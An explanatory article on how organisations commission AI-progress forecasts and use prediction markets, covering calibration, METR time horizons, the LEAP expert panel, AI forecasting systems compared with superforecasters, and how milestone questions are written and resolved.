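# Commissioned forecasts and prediction markets on advanced AI progress

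## What commissioned forecasts and prediction markets on AI are

Commissioned forecasts on artificial intelligence (AI) are probability estimates that an organisation pays for, on questions it chose or approved. The buyers are mostly funders, research institutes, governments and AI companies. A typical question is whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a test by the end of the year, or when machines will outperform people at most kinds of work. Prediction markets produce similar estimates, but no one has to commission them. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price of a contract can serve as a rough probability.

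Much of the demand for these probabilities comes from disagreement among experts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Stating these views as probabilities makes them easier to check later, though it does not settle the dispute.

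### Probability forecasts and calibration

A probability forecast gives the chance, between 0% and 100%, that an event will happen. For an unknown quantity or date, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values, usually by giving a few percentiles, such as the 25th, the 50th (the median) and the 75th. The forecaster considers the true value equally likely to be above or below the median.

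A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a probabilistic forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast still allowed a 30% chance of that result. One result can prove a forecast wrong only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%. Observers can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance, about 70% should happen.

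The check needs many questions. Suppose a forecaster's "70%" events really happen 60% of the time. Over ten questions, an average of six events will happen instead of seven, a difference well within ordinary luck. The ten-point gap reaches twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only at about 84 questions (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 84) = 0.05). Even that figure assumes the questions are independent, and AI questions often are not, since one strong new model can resolve a dozen of them the same way. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

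A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who has noticed that 30% of questions of a certain kind come out "yes" can answer 30% to all of them and be perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't help a buyer tell which questions are more likely to come out "yes".

Because a track record takes so long to build, buyers look for people who already have one from other subjects, known as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes two ways to earn the title. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave it to the most accurate two percent of forecasters in the ACE tournament, sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The company Good Judgment Inc runs open tournaments and certifies a small number of participants. Both reward accuracy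 on geopolitical and similar questions, so the title is not evidence of special knowledge of AI.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many checkable questions about AI rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. A benchmark gives a public score that can settle a forecasting question. The drawback is that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

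Forecasters widely use the time horizon, a measure with no fixed maximum score published by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each of more than a hundred software tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

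A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and unlike most office work, they are self-contained.

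The measure has also risen so fast that its original tasks are becoming too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at twelve hours. METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the leading models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

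### Five instruments

An organisation can get a probability in several ways, which differ in who makes the forecast and what they stand to gain from being right.

In an **expert survey**, specialists give forecasts and are not rewarded for accuracy. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Respondents could claim $50 regardless of their answers. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of year and probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline number is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers warn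 that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting.

A **recruited panel** is smaller, and the organiser chooses its members and surveys them repeatedly. The main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's forecasts and the 1.7 million words of reasoning that accompanied them. Payment terms vary between panels, but returning members always have a record to protect because the organiser can score each person as questions resolve. Organisers usually report a median for each group. They can also see whether returning members have changed their minds. For example, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same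 question about AI's impact nine months apart, so a shift in their answers cannot come from a change in who replied.

In a **prize tournament**, anyone eligible may enter, and the most accurate forecasters win money. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000. Its three rounds of about 30 questions each covered the short, medium and long term, with prize pools of $7,000, $9,000 and $7,500 respectively. Another $20,000 went to the best forecasters across all three rounds, and $6,500 went to essays. Each prize pool went to the top five in its category, so a forecaster who came sixth earned the same as one who came last. A tournament produces a ranking of forecasters as well as a combined forecast on every question.

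Metaculus, the host of that contest, is normally a **forecasting platform**, a site that collects and combines probabilities without trading. Volunteers answer whichever questions interest them, can revise their forecasts at any time, and earn points and a public track record. The site's running aggregate, called the community prediction, can change within hours of a new model's release, whereas survey results are updated only when the next edition is run. Forecasters on Metaculus don't lose a stake when they are wrong, which distinguishes it from a prediction market, though writers often classify it as one and Sarma and colleagues discuss the two together.

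On a **prediction market**, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains that the standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents stands for a 40% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract bought at that price, and such purchases push the price up. The market's forecast is the latest price. Kalshi and Polymarket are the largest real-money markets. On play-money sites such as Manifold, traders stake a currency issued by the site and can earn a larger balance and some standing among other users.

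### One question, from worry to use

A foundation might worry that AI systems will soon do much of the work of AI research, so that progress speeds up faster than anyone can oversee it. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about such an acceleration. The worry as stated, though, is too vague to forecast usefully, because there is no day on which all sides would agree that AI systems were doing "much of the work".

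So the foundation needs a proxy question with a deadline and someone to judge the outcome. One candidate is Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, which copies a Metaculus question. The answer is "yes" if, during 2026, METR estimates that some AI model has a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. At 50% reliability, the question would have been pointless by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of twelve hours. The proxy is also narrower than what the foundation wants to know, because skill at self-contained software tasks is only a part of research.

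Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explained his forecasting routine to the Forecasting Research Institute using a question about the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. He began with the definitions and checked that the organiser had calculated the starting figure, 0.27% at the end of 2024, the same way it would calculate the answer. He then looked for a trend and settled on a doubling every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had been wrong and asked himself why.

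In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its members to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public. In April, the Manifold price for "at least three hours" was 86%. The two results are compatible, although the LEAP figures are medians and the Manifold price is a probability. A median of 3.4 hours implies a better than even chance of passing three hours, but how much better depends on the rest of the distribution.

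Resolution, the official decision on how a question came out, depended here on METR publishing an estimate, which was not guaranteed. METR does not promise to measure every notable model, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had affected its earlier figures. One Manifold trader expected the question to go unresolved because METR might stop measuring with a task set that models had nearly exhausted. On 8 May, while LEAP's survey was still open, METR added an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the three-hour threshold with more than seven months of the year left.

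In LEAP, the median forecast for when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Those dates could help the foundation decide when research on supervising long-running agents has to be ready, but they are less help in choosing which research to fund. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing the probability of an event doesn't help a decision-maker much in judging whether a given action would change it. They advise buyers to use forecasts to build scenarios and to decide in advance which observations should make them revise a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

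### A short chronology

Grace and colleagues began their series of expert surveys in 2016. Paid forecasts on AI followed in 2019, when the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned a set from Metaculus and ran the same questions in parallel on another forecasting site, Hypermind. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Over the winter of 2019–20, Metaculus also ran a smaller series on a separate part of its site, where top forecasters and AI safety experts answered the questions. Metaculus's $50,000 tournament ran from December 2020 to May 2023. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on future benchmark scores.

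The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts spent months in structured argument about threats to humanity, including AI, and the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI at the end. LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts and runs monthly, whereas earlier exercises were occasional.

Two things changed the field in 2026, and one was the amount of money traded. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $2 billion in July 2025 to $53 billion in July 2026. Very little of that trading concerns AI. Between July 2024 and spring 2026, sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up about nine-tenths of the volume on both sites, and the remainder covered AI, the weather and all other topics.

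The other change was the arrival of capable AI forecasters, language-model systems that research questions and give probabilities. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 of them answered 297 scored questions, with professional forecasters for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July the best systems had probably matched superforecasters on an ongoing test. They are also far cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one such system for the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The post estimates that a human team would need weeks and tens of thousands of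 dollars for such a question.

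## How organisations commission AI forecasts, and from whom

Buyers commission forecasts to help them make a decision or monitor a subject. Mantic, a British startup that sells forecasts made by AI, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has also worked for the British government, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Funders usually have a broader purpose. Open Philanthropy commissioned its forecasts as part of a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. A company with one pressing question wants an answer quickly, while a funder that follows a field for years gets more from asking many questions and repeating some of them.

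### The steps and the prices

The buyer and supplier first turn the forecast's purpose into a list of questions. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate with Metaculus on a tournament with four themes: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Organisers may also bring in outside advisers. Metaculus's $50,000 tournament had six advisory board members, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the people who know which results matter work for the companies that produce them.

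The buyer then chooses who will make the forecasts. A platform such as Metaculus offers a large crowd and public results. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, sells their work to governments, charities and companies. A research institute can recruit a panel of specialists, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for LEAP. Since 2026, AI-forecasting startups such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic have been a serious alternative.

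Documented prices are scarce. Open Philanthropy says it doesn't typically publish pages about contractor agreements, but it did publish one for Hypermind. If that contract covered all 111 questions in the funder's set, it cost about $1,100 per question, on top of whatever Metaculus received. Two other known figures cover only prize money, so they understate the full cost of a commission, which includes writing questions, running the site and settling the answers. Metaculus offered $43,500 for accuracy across roughly 90 questions, or about $480 each, and Jacob Steinhardt's contest offered $5,000 per question. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take about a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

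Larger projects may be funded by grants. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of AI agents on real-world tasks, then gave Metaculus $532,400 for a series of tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters. The funder set a broad topic and applicants proposed the projects, whereas under a contract the buyer typically specifies the work.

LEAP pays forecasters both fixed fees and accuracy prizes. A fixed fee gives forecasters a reason to finish the survey but little reason to think hard about it. Accuracy prizes reward careful work, but forecasters can't collect them until the questions resolve, which may take years.

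Many buyers also ask for rationales, or written reasons for each forecast. These can change how a buyer should read a number. For example, the median superforecaster in a LEAP survey published in February 2026 expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many respondents who predicted an early win also thought it would mean little, because the test's design favoured AI. One respondent pointed out that if enough systems took the test, one of them would eventually pass by luck.

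The buyer receives probabilities, usually with rationales and a report. Private clients can keep these confidential. Metaculus promised to make its tournament results public, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes LEAP's questions, resolution criteria and results. Publication lets outsiders check the work. For example, the institute corrected its description of one LEAP result after readers compared it with the question panel members had answered.

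### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP is the best-documented commissioned AI forecasting project. Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls, an individual donor, fund it. It is meant to show what experts believe about AI, specifically those whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and the organisers chose whom to invite on that basis.

Murphy and colleagues drew up lists for four groups of experts. For computer science, they chose highly cited AI authors from several age bands and researchers with top-rated papers at two leading conferences. For economics, they used citation rankings and an existing panel of prominent US economists, and later added people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. They found industry experts in the credits of leading AI models and among technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. They picked policy experts at random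 from the research staff of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes, usually five from each. They also invited everyone on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, and twelve of them joined.

Invitees could recommend other experts, and were asked to name two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This made it less likely that the panel would consist mostly of like-minded friends. The recommendations led to 172 more invitations.

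In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 from policy, 76 from computer science, 76 from industry and 68 from economics. The organisers also invited 67 superforecasters, mostly through Good Judgment, and 60 took part. Most of the roughly 1,400 members of the public had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. To balance this group, the organisers recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree.

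The organisers plan to run a survey about once a month for at least three years, each with five or six questions. The questions cover inputs such as investment and electricity, AI capabilities, adoption, effects on society, and scenarios that combine several outcomes. The first survey dealt with AI progress in general, the second with science, and the third with adoption and social impact. Some questions return each year, while others appear only once, often in response to a new model or a policy dispute.

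Panel members also help shape the questions. In the first survey, they described the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words, and the organisers turned the common answers into a list. In the second survey, the organisers asked what share of the panel's experts would consider each item a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

Members see background information, past data where it exists and the full resolution criteria before they answer. Even so, the organisers had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters read it in opposite ways.

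Experts receive $166.67 per survey, or $2,000 for all twelve in a year. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes, which works out to roughly $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. The true rates are probably lower, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page. Nothing suggests that the experts' forecasts are worth four times as much, so the gap presumably reflects the fee needed to get senior professors to answer.

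If everyone on the panel completed every survey, the fees would be about $73,000 per survey, or about $870,000 a year, before prizes and staff costs. Actual fees are lower because some people drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by 4% between the second and third.

Members can also win prizes for accuracy and for the quality of their rationales. Human and AI judges score the rationales against criteria that the organisers keep secret to stop people writing to fit them. Expert rationales averaged 92 words. The organisers removed two experts and 35 members of the public who had rushed through the surveys and written almost nothing. However, some responses were fast because several panel members skip questions on which they have inside information. This is fair to the other contestants, but the panel loses some of its best-informed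 members on those questions.

### What selection does to the result

In an open survey, anyone who sees the invitation can answer. The organiser has no list of the people who didn't respond, so can't tell how they differ from those who did. People with strong views may be more likely to respond, and the result may then reflect their views more than expert opinion as a whole.

Earlier surveys of AI researchers suggest that respondents are not representative of the field. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which theoretical AI researchers were more likely to respond and more likely to worry about the effects of AI. In the first survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents. Both traits were associated with more optimistic views about the timing of human-level AI.

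LEAP's members also chose whether to take part, and most invitees did not. The organisers' four lists eventually held about 4,000 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Most of the other experts presumably joined through recommendations. Grace and colleagues got a 15% response to their 2023 survey, which required much less commitment. LEAP's advantage over an open survey is that its organisers know whom they invited and can see who did not take part.

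People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The organisers defined such ties broadly, including anyone who works on AI safety and anyone whose employer has received funding linked to the movement. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Both groups might expect faster AI progress than other experts do, in which case the two distortions would partly cancel out.

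The organisers corrected for these differences with raking, a method pollsters often use. It gives more weight to people from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented ones, and repeats the adjustment until the weighted panel roughly matches the list of invitees on every chosen characteristic. The characteristics here were age, experience, gender, continent, education, links to effective altruism and employment at a top lab. The organisers also gave the four fields equal weight, because policy specialists made up 16% of invitees but 34% of respondents. These adjustments did not substantially change the main results.

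That is reassuring, but raking can only correct for traits that the organisers measured. A busy lab researcher who ignores the invitation may have different expectations from a colleague who accepts it, and weighting the colleague's answers can't reveal that. The weighted results also rely heavily on a few people, since at most about 27 respondents worked at top labs and they represent nearly a fifth of the target population. However, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between the four fields, so the exact mix of economists and computer scientists probably matters little. It is harder to test whether people willing to answer monthly surveys differ from those who aren't.

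### AI forecasters as a supplier

A buyer who hires an AI forecaster doesn't have to recruit people or deal with dropouts. The systems are usually built on general-purpose language models, with extra software that guides them through the research. For Astral Codex Ten's question about the common cold, FutureSearch's system started three subagents, helper processes that each research part of the question. Two minutes later, it had read 16 websites and was checking whether homes could widely adopt an air-cleaning technology. The finished answer cited 212 sources. It explained the low probability by listing the things that would all have to go right, from developing treatments against hundreds of viruses to persuading people to use them.

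Other systems use more stages. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material and filters out irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, runs several research services at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question, and combines the results of repeated runs. Metaculus relays this description from the developer and doesn't claim to know which parts helped the bot win.

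Metaculus also enters ordinary language models with a much simpler set-up. Each model gets a news summary and a fixed prompt, which contains instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be "yes" or "no", along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. At least one of these entries finished in the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026. The specialised systems' extra software may therefore have become more valuable, although Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general-purpose models only about six months behind those systems in November 2026.

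Speed is the most obvious advantage. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. But the forecaster also says the systems can't open certain web pages, sometimes misapply probability and can be too confident in their own reasoning.

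Developers can also refine a forecasting system by testing it on past events. They give it only the information available before an event, change its instructions and see whether the forecast improves. They can repeat this as often as they like because the system, unlike a person, doesn't remember earlier attempts.

All this has brought the price down, although Hindustan Times expects that startups selling to hedge funds and governments charge more than the few dollars FutureSearch does. Building a competitive system can also be cheap. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system that won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Four of the startups it beat had raised more than $15 million between them.

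Preseen's co-founder says hedge funds have been the quickest to buy because they can act fast when they see a chance to make money. Researchers also use the systems. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, presents forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. The low price makes it practical for such buyers to ask hundreds of questions instead of a handful, though they still have to decide what to ask and whether to trust the answers.

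### How accurate AI forecasters are on general questions

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates the dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. The July 2026 finding of probable parity was based on systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, whose overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the top entry, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

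Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. Developers enter AI forecasters, known as bots, and compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Metaculus selects ten professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for each season. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

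| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress during the first four seasons and then almost closed the gap within a year. The spring result rests on only 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individual people still had an edge in the summer, when they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

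The results also suggest that a buyer of AI forecasts would probably do better to combine a few strong systems than to average everything available. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten leading bots scored around −2. Adding many more bots made the forecasts worse, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, hundreds of people and machines forecast the same events over about four months. AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September 2026, the first time one had won. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI system winning that summer's contest at 15%.

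A rank in the Cup can be misleading, because many entrants answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot run by Metaculus ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. The Cup's entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. They earn points for being closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favours a bot that can update its forecasts around the clock.

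### Objections from Good Judgment and others

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but its objections are specific enough to check.

The human scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas Good Judgment's teams normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute had already acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that another round of the same kind would only produce newer scores that become outdated in the same way.

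FutureEval avoids the problem of old scores because its professionals answer new questions each season. In July 2026, Good Judgment praised it for this and pointed out that the professionals had won every season by a large margin. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the large margin had disappeared in the spring season.

Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from existing data, while Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Good Judgment also notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far lean towards short time horizons. FutureEval only partly answers these objections. One of its spring questions, whether OpenAI would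 file for a stock market listing by mid-March, calls for some judgement, but all of the spring questions resolved within months. The bots beat the professionals on numerical questions and lost on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

The most serious charge against AI forecasting systems is that they copy market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A buyer would gain little from a system like that, because anyone can look up the market price for free.

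Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who only copies the price shown would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard had scored 70.9 or lower. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi AI's best system had 76.6, so copying the price cannot explain either score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right. The possibility of copying therefore gives good reason to doubt most of the entries, but little reason to doubt that the best system matches the superforecasters.

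Neither of them has shown beyond doubt that it can beat the market. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which reflects newer information than the price forecasters saw. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses this later price in scoring because the competing systems have tools and can look things up. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 was reliably better than the market and 442 were reliably worse. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

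Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test with a similar result. The newspaper compared an AI forecaster with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its rationales, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The test was narrow and covered a subject where market prices are unusually informative.

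Commissioning a forecast is harder when no market covers the question. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the market price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Commercial systems have research tools that those models lack, so they should do better, but the benchmark's market scores don't show by how much. Most of the evidence for AI forecasters also comes from questions that resolve within months, while LEAP's questions are about 2030 and 2040. AI forecasters' record on AI progress itself has been poor so far.

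## Writing questions about AI milestones and settling the answers

In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended his list of predictions for the next twelve months in the annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but Benaich gave no definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Jason Lee (2026) asks what anyone could grade this prediction against. Benaich grades the report's predictions every year, and fairly strictly, since a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Of the previous year's ten predictions, two came true, five were partly true and three failed.

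Good resolution criteria lead people who disagree about AI to the same answer. This is easiest when the event is narrow, such as a score on a public leaderboard, but buyers usually care about something broader. A good proxy question uses a narrow event that nearly always happens if the broad one does and almost never happens otherwise.

Suppose a foundation believes there is a 30% chance that AI will do most AI research by a certain date. It chooses a proxy question that has an 80% chance of coming out "yes" if that happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The correct forecast for the proxy is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%, which is higher than the 30% chance of the event itself. If the proxy comes out "yes", the chance that AI is doing most AI research is only (0.8 × 0.3) / 0.38, or about 63%. Better forecasters can't fix these problems, because they result from the choice of question.

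The writer also has to choose thresholds that leave the answer in doubt. A forecast of whether yearly investment in AI research will exceed $100 trillion is uninformative because the answer is already clear. Extreme thresholds can also change what a question measures. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may depend on a few unusual jobs that are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons.

### Choosing a measure

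Benchmark scores are popular because they are public and easy to check, but they can be hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, untrained people could solve all 135 puzzles and every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The models could have solved more than 1% of the puzzles and still scored that low, because the score depends on how many actions they took. It divides the number of actions a good first-time player needed by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the player took 10 gets 1% for that level.

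Scores also depend on the software around a model. With a hand-built set-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, bars such set-ups from its official leaderboard and lists them separately. A question about "the top score on ARC-AGI-3" would have to specify which leaderboard counts.

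According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the researcher François Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would represent real progress towards AGI. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning between requests. A forecasting question on this benchmark would have been useful for about six months.

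A benchmark score can also depend on who runs the test. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The starting score for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 25% and came from OpenAI's own tests of its o3 model. The final score came from tests by Epoch AI, a research institute that also helped analyse the survey results. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 had reached at most 18.7%. Forecasters were therefore extrapolating from a score that wasn't comparable with the one that would settle the question.

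**Time horizons** have no ceiling, but their exact level depends on how METR analyses its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions. Accounting for the human experts' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

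The Mythos estimate was only about 3% over the threshold in Manifold's three-hour question, so a different but reasonable method could have changed which model passed first. A question about the doubling time would have been less sensitive to the choice of method.

Critics also question what time horizons capture. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data from messier, real work inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success in the company's own work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

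**Revenue** shows whether customers will pay for AI, which test scores don't measure. However, private companies rarely publish full accounts, so question writers often depend on press reports. AI Digest gave its forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year.

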